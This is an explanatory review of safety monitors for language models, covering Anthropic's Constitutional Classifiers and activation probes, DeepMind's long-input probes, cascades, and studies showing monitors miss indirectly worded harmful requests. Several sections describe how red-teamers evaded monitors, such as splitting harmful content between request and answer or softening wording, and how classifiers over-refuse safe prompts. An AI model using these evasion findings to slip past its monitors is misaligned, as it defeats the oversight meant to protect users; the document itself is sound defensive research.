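Sharma and colleagues estimate that the classifiers add 23.7% to compute. They calculated this from prices per token and did not measure it in a running service. Nearly all of the text the classifiers processed was input, which averaged about 19,300 tokens per conversation, compared with 600 for the answers. The successor to this first-generation method, Constitutional Classifiers++, also uses the main model's activations.

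### A before-and-after test of the Jev filter

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgement a developer specifies. Cognetti and Krishnamachari placed it in front of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion weights. They used 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 450 prompts from XSTest, of which 200 are unsafe and 250 are safe but sound alarming. In the main setup, Jev blocked every prompt with a harm score of at least 0.5.

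| Arrangement | AdvBench prompts answered (of 520) | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered (of 200) | Safe XSTest prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main model alone | 349 | 178 | 3 |
| Jev reads requests, threshold 0.5 | 2 | 15 | 27 |
| Jev reads requests, threshold 0.765 | 4 | 29 | 10 |
| Jev reads requests, and answers in doubtful cases | 3 | 37 | 10 |

At the 0.5 threshold, the filter blocked 698 harmful prompts, 188 of which the main model would have refused anyway. The filter missed 17 of the 527 prompts that the model answered without the filter, and 5 of the 193 that the model refused. Jev's recall was therefore almost the same for both groups, whereas the monitors in Karne's comparison had lower recall on answered requests.

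The last row of the table is a test of whether reading answers helps. Jev blocked prompts with scores of 0.9 or more and let through those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the main model wrote an answer and Jev judged it without seeing the prompt. This reduced refusals of safe prompts from 27 to 10, but raising the threshold for requests to 0.765 instead produced the same 10 refusals, and fewer harmful prompts got an answer. The check on answers was also unreliable. Of the 13 answers it blocked, one of the researchers judged seven harmful and six safe. With all the thresholds tuned together, the two-stage filter did slightly better than the simple one, but not on prompts held back from the tuning.

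These counts treat a prompt as answered if the text contained none of 14 phrases typical of refusals. In a sample of 40 harmful prompts that the unguarded model had answered by this measure, only 34 of the answers were actually harmful. The researchers also retuned the threshold on the same prompts they used to test it. When they instead chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts to keep refusals of safe prompts within 10%, 14% of the safe prompts in the remaining 40% were refused.

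A more basic limitation is that the harmful prompts are openly harmful requests. AdvBench is especially easy, as Jev gives its prompts an average harm score of 0.98, compared with 0.87 for the unsafe XSTest prompts. The tests leave out disguised requests, harm that builds up over several turns, and harmless-looking questions that add up to a dangerous project. The reduction from 349 to 2 therefore shows that Jev recognises open requests and that such a filter greatly helps a small model with weak refusals. A leading model would probably refuse more of these prompts by itself, leaving less for the filter to prevent. Attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many published defences, including some that use several filters in a row.

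### Why harmless questions set off a classifier

Over-refusal means turning away a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Röttger and colleagues built XSTest in 2024 to measure it, and included unsafe prompts as a contrast so that a system could not score well by answering everything. Sharma and colleagues chose their thresholds using OR-Bench, a similar test from 2024, and allowed refusals on it to rise by no more than 5 percentage points.

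A classifier learns whatever separates safe from unsafe examples. If words such as "choke" and "shoot" appear mostly in unsafe examples, they can raise the score even when the meaning is harmless. Jev gave a score of 0.88 to a question about how best to choke an opponent in judo, but only 0.47 to one about how to snipe a local politician. Any threshold that blocked the sniping question would also block the judo question.

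The Qwen Team tried to make the classifier less likely to treat individual words as signs of danger by writing training examples in pairs. For the verb "make", it paired a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake.

Difficult subject matter causes false alarms too. Sharma and colleagues' second system flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so being better at chemistry seems to help. In a set of everyday chemistry questions, the main model refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals they caused in general traffic.

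A recent classifier by Islam and colleagues develops the most plausible innocent interpretation of a prompt and the most plausible harmful one, then compares them. An earlier version wrote out this reasoning, but the new one does it internally, using 32 special tokens, and is 19 times as fast when it handles one prompt at a time. The gain is mostly in speed, since its F1 of 89 on the WildGuardMix test is the same as WildGuard's.

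Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, attribute over-refusal to judging the request alone. A monitor that does this must treat a risky question as if the answer will be harmful, even though the main model might have responded with a warning or a refusal. Their system, OutGuard, uses the activations of models that accept both images and text to predict whether the answer will be harmful, so it is not a text classifier. On the safe XSTest prompts, each paired with a matching picture, OutGuard refused 58% with one main model and 63% with another, while the comparison methods refused between 71% and 100%.

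That is an improvement, but OutGuard still refused most of these harmless prompts. XSTest questions were chosen because they sound dangerous, so refusals should be much rarer in ordinary traffic. However, some users, such as toxicologists and crime novelists, routinely ask questions like these.

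## What is gained by reading the model's internal activations?

In Anthropic's tests, monitoring with probes took far less compute because they reused the main model's activations, and a probe combined with a text classifier caught more attacks than either did alone. It is much less certain how well probes work against attackers who adapt to them.

### How a linear probe works

The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

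z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b

p(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a₁ to a_d are the activations for the current token. Training sets the weights w and the constant b but leaves the main model's weights unchanged. The second formula is the sigmoid function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5, and b is −1. Then z is 1.5, and the probability is 0.82. The method works only if a weighted sum of the activations can separate harmful texts from harmless ones.

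Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the computation a probe needs when the main model has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads every activation does one multiplication and one addition for each, or 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe can also score an answer while the main model is writing it, whereas a separate classifier always runs at least one step behind.

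These savings depend on already having the activations. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tested probes on text that other models had written. The researchers had to run that text through Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion weights, to get activations, which eliminated most of the savings. Companies that use a closed model over the internet usually cannot see its activations, so probes are mainly a tool for model developers and people who run open models themselves.

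Developers can also reuse the main model's computation by retraining a copy of its last layer as a classifier. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with linear probes on requests for help with biological weapons. The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier that cost 2% as much to run as the main model, and the retrained layer performed about as well as one that cost 25% as much. None of the attackers in this test had targeted these monitors.

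### From token scores to a decision

A probe gives a score for every token, and developers have to combine these scores into one decision. Averaging them works poorly on long inputs, because a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average. If 50 tokens in a text of 10,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.054, almost the same as for a harmless text.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore used an exponential moving average, in which each new value is the mean of the current token's score and the previous value. The highest value becomes the score for the whole text. In the example, the moving average passes 0.8 after four dangerous tokens. On their test set, a probe that averaged over the whole text did worse than the smallest separate classifier, while the one with the moving average did better than a classifier more than three times that size.

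Taking the highest value means that a single odd token can set off an alarm. To reduce this risk, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues averaged z over the latest 16 tokens during training, so the probe gives a high score only if several tokens in a row look harmful. Much longer windows made the probe worse. For deployment, they replaced the 16-token window with a moving average, so the software has to store only one number between tokens.

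A probe that scores unfinished text is harder to train, because each label describes a complete exchange. Two conversations might begin with the same harmless chemistry question before one turns to weapons and the other stays harmless. The shared opening would have different labels in the two conversations, so ordinary training would push its score towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

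The team solved this by giving the most suspicious tokens the most weight in training:

loss = Σₜ uₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

uₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

In these formulas, z̄ₜ is the smoothed value at token t, σ is the sigmoid function, y is the label of the exchange, and BCE is the measure of error that the first Constitutional Classifiers used. τ determines how strongly training concentrates on the highest values. The paper sets τ to 1, which gives a token with a value of 3 about 400 times the weight of one with a value of −3.

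The probe can therefore give the shared opening a low score with almost no penalty. If it gives a high score to any token in a harmless conversation, that token gets most of the weight and the penalty is large. This suits how developers use the probe, since one false alarm is enough to interrupt an answer.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teaming, with thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, and more succeeded when it read fewer layers. The probe beat the smaller of two text classifiers and almost matched the larger, which the team built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The team then tested complete systems against people, who could adapt their attacks.

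### Judging an answer together with its request

The first Constitutional Classifiers checked the request and the answer separately. Further red-teaming showed that attackers could exploit this by scattering a harmful request among innocent material, or by having the main model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request.

Such attacks also made the main model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on science questions from GPQA, but two disguising techniques lowered this to 49% and 32%. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive poor advice. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues find this only slightly reassuring, because the difference between 49% and 32% suggests that other techniques could reduce accuracy less.

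The team replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then rereads it together with the answer as it is written. This makes it harder to hide harmful content by splitting it between the request and the answer. For comparison, the team also built an updated version of the older design, with classifiers for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons.

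Anthropic paid people to try to make both systems answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find.

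The exchange classifier's main drawback was that it used 50% more compute than the older design, because a larger model had to read the answers.

### Saving the expensive check for suspicious cases

To reduce this cost, the team built a cascade. A small classifier read every exchange and passed suspicious ones to a larger classifier about three times its size. The average cost of such a system is

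cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the first uses a third of a unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.43 units per exchange. The first stage accounts for about 77% of this, so reducing its compute would save the most.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, since the new second-stage classifier by itself used a third as much compute as the exchange classifier.

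A cascade can be more accurate than its stronger stage alone. In the earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the two stages tended to make different mistakes, so the weaker one cleared many harmless requests that the stronger one would have wrongly flagged. But the researchers warned that this may not hold against an attacker, who only has to get a request past the weaker stage to keep the stronger one from checking it.

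Anthropic's paid attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the cascade, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of their attacks got detailed answers to all eight questions. However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty results are therefore better evidence of what its participants could do than of what the most capable attackers could do.

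### Combining the probe with a text classifier

In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the small classifier as the first stage. It scores every exchange, and a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads only those above a threshold. The system then combines the two values of z:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Combining the probe with the text classifier helps because their scores on attacks agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers did. On the recorded attacks, the probe and the text classifier together outperformed a pair of text classifiers that took more compute to run. The team chose the best mix of scores for each pair on the same attacks it used for the comparison, which makes all the pairs look somewhat better than they are. For the probe and the text classifier, however, an equal mix did nearly as well as the best one.

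| System | Compute, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

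The compute percentages compare each monitoring system with the older design. The final system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade and a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. For an operator, the compute that monitoring adds to running the main model matters more. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the system that Sharma and colleagues published in 2025.

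The reduction in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues estimated from 5,000 conversations. Refusals fell by only about a third compared with the updated older design in the table, and rose compared with the cascade. The systems ran at different times and protected different versions of Claude, so small differences between these rates may not be meaningful.

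Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where the system scored real traffic but its decisions did not affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the complete system would have refused about 500 queries per million. Anthropic describes these queries as harmless, but the paper counts all refused queries, some of which may have been harmful. The false positive rate could therefore be lower than 0.05%.

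In about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, attackers made roughly 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. This is encouraging, but the counts are too small to show clearly that the final system is more secure than the older design. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and if they occurred independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

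Before the cascade test, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and began giving attackers practice questions with their marking criteria. These changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the later results more impressive. But the final system protected a newer main model, which may have refused more by itself. Anthropic did not run the same contest on that model without the monitor, so the results do not show how many harmful answers the monitor prevented. Anthropic also built the system, organised the contest and chose the measure of success.

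The team learned from the deployment that a good classifier is of little use if the software around it fails. Bugs in that software sometimes let harmful answers through, as a bug had in the first red-teaming contest.

### Google DeepMind's probes and very long inputs

AI developers have also begun using probes against cyberattacks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying them to detect possible misuse of Claude as it writes. In January, Kramár and colleagues described Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini, which read only the user's input. Misuse is hard to detect in cybersecurity because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers.

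The team trained most of its probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short. Users can give Gemini inputs of about a million tokens, so the team also tested the probes on short requests surrounded by large amounts of code. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of attacks in these long inputs.

An attention probe did only slightly better. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, which turns each token's activations into a list of numbers yⱼ. Several parts of the probe, called heads, then learn which tokens deserve the most weight. One head computes

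score = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

where training sets q and v. The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding up the results. The first product determines how much weight a token gets and the second determines its score. The result is still an average, however. Even if a harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, it makes up only 0.1% of the total among a million ordinary tokens. This probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

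The team's MultiMax probe instead takes the highest token score from each head and adds these together:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

A MultiMax probe uses each head's highest score, so harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage. But a long input gives every head more chances to produce an unusually high score by accident. One MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of the long harmless inputs. Another, with twice as many heads, flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs.

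The probe the team selected for further tests is a compromise that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Like Anthropic's smoothing, it requires evidence from several neighbouring tokens, but harmless text elsewhere does not affect its score.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted test error |
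|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

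The weighted test error combines mistakes on nine sets of prompts and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The new ways of combining scores achieved a similar result with training on short examples alone.

A method that works well on one kind of input may do badly on another. The moving average that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used reduced the share of long attacks missed to 1.7%, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues tuned their training procedure for larger probes, which may have put simple linear probes at a disadvantage. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns.

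Results also varied with the random numbers used to start training, so the team trained 100 versions of each design and kept the one that did best on a separate set of prompts. Choosing a better design helped much more than choosing the best version of a given design. An automated search called AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found designs similar to MultiMax, and its best probe performed about as well as the selected one.

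### A cascade with two thresholds

Kramár and colleagues combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they instructed to identify cyberattacks. The cascade uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, to decide what to do with the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, treat the request as harmless;
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, let the language model decide;
- if s ≥ τ₂, treat the request as harmful.

Anthropic's final system, by contrast, has a single threshold for passing cases on, so its probe can let a request through but cannot block one by itself.

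With the best thresholds, the cascade had a lower test error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of requests sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. By the cost formula above, one-fiftieth fits 3% better, unless the requests sent to Flash were unusually short. The error bars are wide and overlap, so the evidence is much stronger for lower cost than for better accuracy.

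This result is possible even though Flash was more accurate than the probe by itself, because each caught some cases that the other missed. For example, the probe missed half as many long attacks as Flash did, and Flash missed half as many disguised attacks as the probe did. The cascade benefits when the probe is confident and right about a request that Flash would have misjudged.

Google has since deployed probes in Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed that deployment. They do not report how many attacks these probes have stopped.

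### Are activations harder to fool than text?

Anthropic argues that an attacker can trick a model into giving a harmful answer much more easily than they can manipulate its internal activations. This is plausible because, to answer a disguised request, the model has to work out what it means, and its activations may reveal that meaning. Anthropic's final system held up well against paid attackers, but it combined a probe of the activations with a text classifier, so the test does not show how hard the probe alone is to fool.

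Other results are less encouraging. The selected Gemini probe missed 42% of attacks that another language model had disguised, about twice the share that Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor. The probe Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked none of the prompts designed to get past it.

A probe may also learn something simpler than harmfulness. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues (2026), who found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and on how instructions were phrased. Simple classifiers that only counted words did just as well, and both failed on new types of data. Developers can easily check for this by training a word-counting classifier on the same examples. If it matches the probe,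 the test gives no evidence that reading activations adds anything beyond the words.

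## Do monitors catch the failures that the model itself lets through?

Monitors catch some of the harmful requests that the main model would answer, but they usually catch a larger share of the harmful requests it would refuse. In a test of seven monitors, Karne found this weakness in all of them, and combining monitors did little to fix it. Other studies suggest that a second monitor helps more when it works differently from the first.

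### Why layers of defence may fail together

Operators use several monitors in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The main model's own refusals are another layer of defence. How much each layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on different requests, which operators seldom check.

Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for this. If two monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same harmful requests, then

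share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each monitor misses 20%. If their misses are independent, ρ is 0 and both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If ρ is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.16, or 8 percentage points, and both miss 12%. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, 120 get past the pair instead of 40. The second monitor is still useful, since 200 would get past the first one alone, but it is worth only half as much as the operator expected.

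Engineers tested the same premise in ordinary software long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the computer accepts the result that most versions give. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

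The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on only about 126 tests.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The students were told not to discuss the project, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Another possibility is that unusual mistakes are easier to find in testing, so the common ones remain.

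Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that these critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also concluded that the arguments for independent failure are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. The original experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded that a calculation which assumes independence can overstate reliability, not that separate versions are useless. Calculations that assume monitors fail independently could overstate reliability too.

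### Requests that the main model answers

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each. Two language models checked that the versions asked for the same thing, and two people confirmed this for nearly all of a sample of 100.

The main model, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of the requests in the blunt wording, 71 in the direct wording and 340 in the indirect wording. It refused 344 requests in the blunt wording but answered them in at least one softer wording. Two automatic graders compared these answers with the original requests, and for 297 of the 344 they agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

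The seven monitors were four text classifiers, two probes and Latent Guard, which compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. The table's two percentage columns cover the indirect wording, where the main model refused 307 requests and answered 340. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a wording that the monitor missed and the model answered.

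| Monitor | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

A test with only blunt requests would have ranked these monitors in the wrong order. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt requests and gpt-oss-safeguard only 76%, but Qwen3Guard missed 92 more of the 344 than gpt-oss-safeguard did, so it would let more failures through.

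Monitors may flag answered requests less often than refused ones partly because the answered requests are milder. Karne checked this by dividing the requests into eight types of harm. The gap remained in every type when the results of the four text classifiers were pooled, but it reversed in 4 of the 32 comparisons for individual classifiers. Comparing different wordings of the same request avoids the problem of differing severity. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the requests when they were worded bluntly and 15% when they were worded indirectly.

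Qwen3-32B, a second main model, answered even more of the indirect requests. The best text classifier missed 195 of the 470 requests that this model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. With gpt-oss-safeguard as the monitor, the gap between refused and answered requests almost disappeared in the indirect wording, so the size of the gap depends on which monitor is paired with which model.

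Some monitors miss far fewer requests when the threshold is looser. At a false positive rate of 10%, WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests, compared with 177 at 1%, but few operators could tolerate flagging a tenth of their harmless traffic. The results also depend on which harmless traffic is used to set the threshold. When Karne set the 1% threshold on a different public collection of chats, WildGuard missed 258 requests.

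Karne attributes the misses to how openly a request states its aim. In the main model, the activations associated with harm grew weaker as the wording of a request grew softer, so a probe that relies on them is also weaker on softly worded requests. To test the idea in a text classifier, Karne took the average difference between the activations for indirect and blunt wordings and added it to Qwen3Guard's activations, leaving the text unchanged. The share of answered requests that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect. A difference calculated from harmless requests alone raised the share to 96%, so the classifier seems to treat blunt language itself as a sign of harm. Karne tested only one classifier this way.

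### Why adding monitors helped so little

If an operator blocks every request that either of two monitors flags, the monitors' false alarms add up. To keep the total false alarm rate at 1%, the operator has to set both thresholds so that each monitor flags fewer requests, and each monitor misses more harmful requests than it would alone.

Karne tested all 21 pairs of monitors under this limit. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 163 of the 344 requests, more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. All seven monitors together missed 184. When the best pair kept its original thresholds, it missed only 108, but its false positive rate rose to 1.8%. At that rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have missed 116, so adding WildGuard reduced the misses by only eight.

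Fifteen of the 21 pairs of monitors missed more requests together than they would have if their failures were independent, but the excess was fairly small, at most 23 requests. With independent failures, the best pair would have missed 149 requests, barely fewer than the 153 missed by the best single monitor, so the second monitor would still hardly have been justified. Pairs did poorly mainly because the two monitors had to share one limit on false alarms.

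These figures understate how much the monitors have in common. The prediction uses each monitor's miss rate on the 344 requests, which soft wording had already raised for all seven. A calculation based on their recall for blunt requests would have predicted far better protection than any pair gave.

### What retraining repaired and what it cost

Karne then tried to make Qwen3Guard less sensitive to wording, training it on examples from 450 of the 647 requests and testing it on the rest. Karne reset the threshold of every retrained version to flag 1% of ordinary traffic, so the added false alarms appear in special kinds of harmless requests. In the table, "alarming" requests are the safe XSTest prompts, and the last column is the average recall on 24 test sets not used in training.

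| Training examples | Answered requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless alarming requests flagged | Recall on other test sets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
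| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Training the classifier on harmful requests in all three wordings almost closed the gap. But because it had seen indirect wording only in harmful examples, it began to flag harmless indirect requests. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data corrected most of this. It also halved the false alarms triggered by words that sound dangerous, though the classifier still raised about twelve times as many of these as the original.

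A common remedy for false alarms is to train the classifier on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. When Karne did this with requests from OR-Bench, the version trained on the original wording caught 4% of the harmful requests that the model answered, down from 42%. Many OR-Bench requests are indirect, so the classifier apparently learned that indirect requests are safe.

The rise from 24% to 89% was measured on test requests that Karne reworded using the same procedure as for the training examples. The rise from 44% to 55% on other test sets is probably a better guide to what to expect on unfamiliar requests. Karne did not retrain any probes. Training the main model to avoid its monitor's alerts is riskier than retraining the monitor, because it can weaken the signal the monitor uses without removing the fault.

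### Comparing monitors with the model's own refusals

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared monitors that read a model's activations with the model's own refusals. They treated each refusal as an alert, so they could calculate recall and a false positive rate for refusals too. They tested 38 monitors on 15 open models, using 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless requests, most of them reworded to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless ones look harmful.

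The median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. A monitor that then flagged fewer harmful requests than the model refused would be a worse detector than the model itself.

Latent Guard caught more harmful requests when it read the model's activations later. At the end of the user's request, it caught 23% and did worse than the model's own refusals in 13 of the 15 models. Just before the reply began, it caught 44% and did better than the refusals in 12 models. Llama Guard 3, which reads only the text, caught 39.5%.

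By the later point, the activations reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues tested this with requests that one model refused and another answered. A score that depended only on the request could not match both decisions, but the later scores tended to follow each model's own decision. Every monitor that did better than the refusals depended on the model's decision in this way. Training the later probes on more examples labelled for harm made them depend less on the decision and catch fewer harmful requests.

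A monitor of this kind partly duplicates the main model's refusals. The later version of Latent Guard flagged 94% of the harmful requests that the model refused, but only 18% of those it answered. The model refused 32% of the harmful requests. As a share of all harmful requests, the monitor therefore missed about 2% that the model refused (0.32 × 0.06) and flagged about 12% that the model answered (0.68 × 0.18).

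Even those 12 points may include few real failures. The study counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained certain phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of those phrases. The audit sampled answers whether or not the monitor had flagged them, so the share of real failures among flagged answers is unknown.

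The earlier reading of the activations is more independent of the model's decision, but it added little to what the text already revealed. A linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each kind caught 31.5% of the harmful requests, while a similar classifier that used only the text caught 33%.

The comparison with refusals somewhat understates the value of monitors, because an operator uses a monitor in addition to the model's refusals. A monitor with lower recall than the refusals can still prevent failures if it catches requests that the model doesn't refuse. But the best monitors here flagged only about a fifth of the answered requests, and Llama Guard 3 did as well as the monitors that read activations. The thresholds are also imprecise, since each is based on about 24 harmless requests that the model refused.

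### When monitors complement each other

Anthropic's results look more favourable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested a probe and a text classifier, which did better together than either did alone. Their monitors differed from Karne's in several ways that might explain the difference in results.

How well monitors complement each other probably depends more on the variety of their training examples than on using different training data. Anthropic varied the wording of its examples, and Karne's retraining shows how much that can help. Different training data does not explain the results, because Anthropic's monitors complemented each other after training on the same kind of data, and many of the misses by Karne's text classifiers overlapped even though the classifiers came from different organisations.

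Anthropic's monitors also covered only weapons of mass destruction, a narrow field where technical terms may reveal a request's aim even when the request never states it. Karne's breakdown by type of harm can't show whether this narrow scope helped, because those text classifiers had to cover every type at once.

A more promising explanation is that Anthropic's monitors read the answer as well as the request, while those in the other two studies read only the request. The answer to an indirect request may state the harmful information openly, so a monitor that depends on explicit wording could detect it. The lower rate of successful attacks on Anthropic's exchange classifier fits this explanation. Running monitors on the answers to Karne's 344 requests would test it directly.

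How an operator combines the scores affects the results. Anthropic added the two scores, whereas in most of Karne's tests either monitor could block a request by itself. Karne also tried converting the monitors' scores to ranks and averaging them. Only the average of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone, which was the best single monitor. The average missed 133 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

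But that is a demanding standard, because most pairs did not include gpt-oss-safeguard. In seven of the 21 pairs, the average beat both monitors in the pair. Qwen3Guard missed 245 requests and the linear probe missed 270, but their average missed 225. They missed 274 when either could block a request. Averaging worked less well for monitors of unequal strength. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard averaged with the linear probe missed 181, more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Anthropic's probe was nearly as good as its larger text classifier, which may be one reason combining them worked. So Karne's results conflict less with Anthropic's than they appear to from the headline figures.

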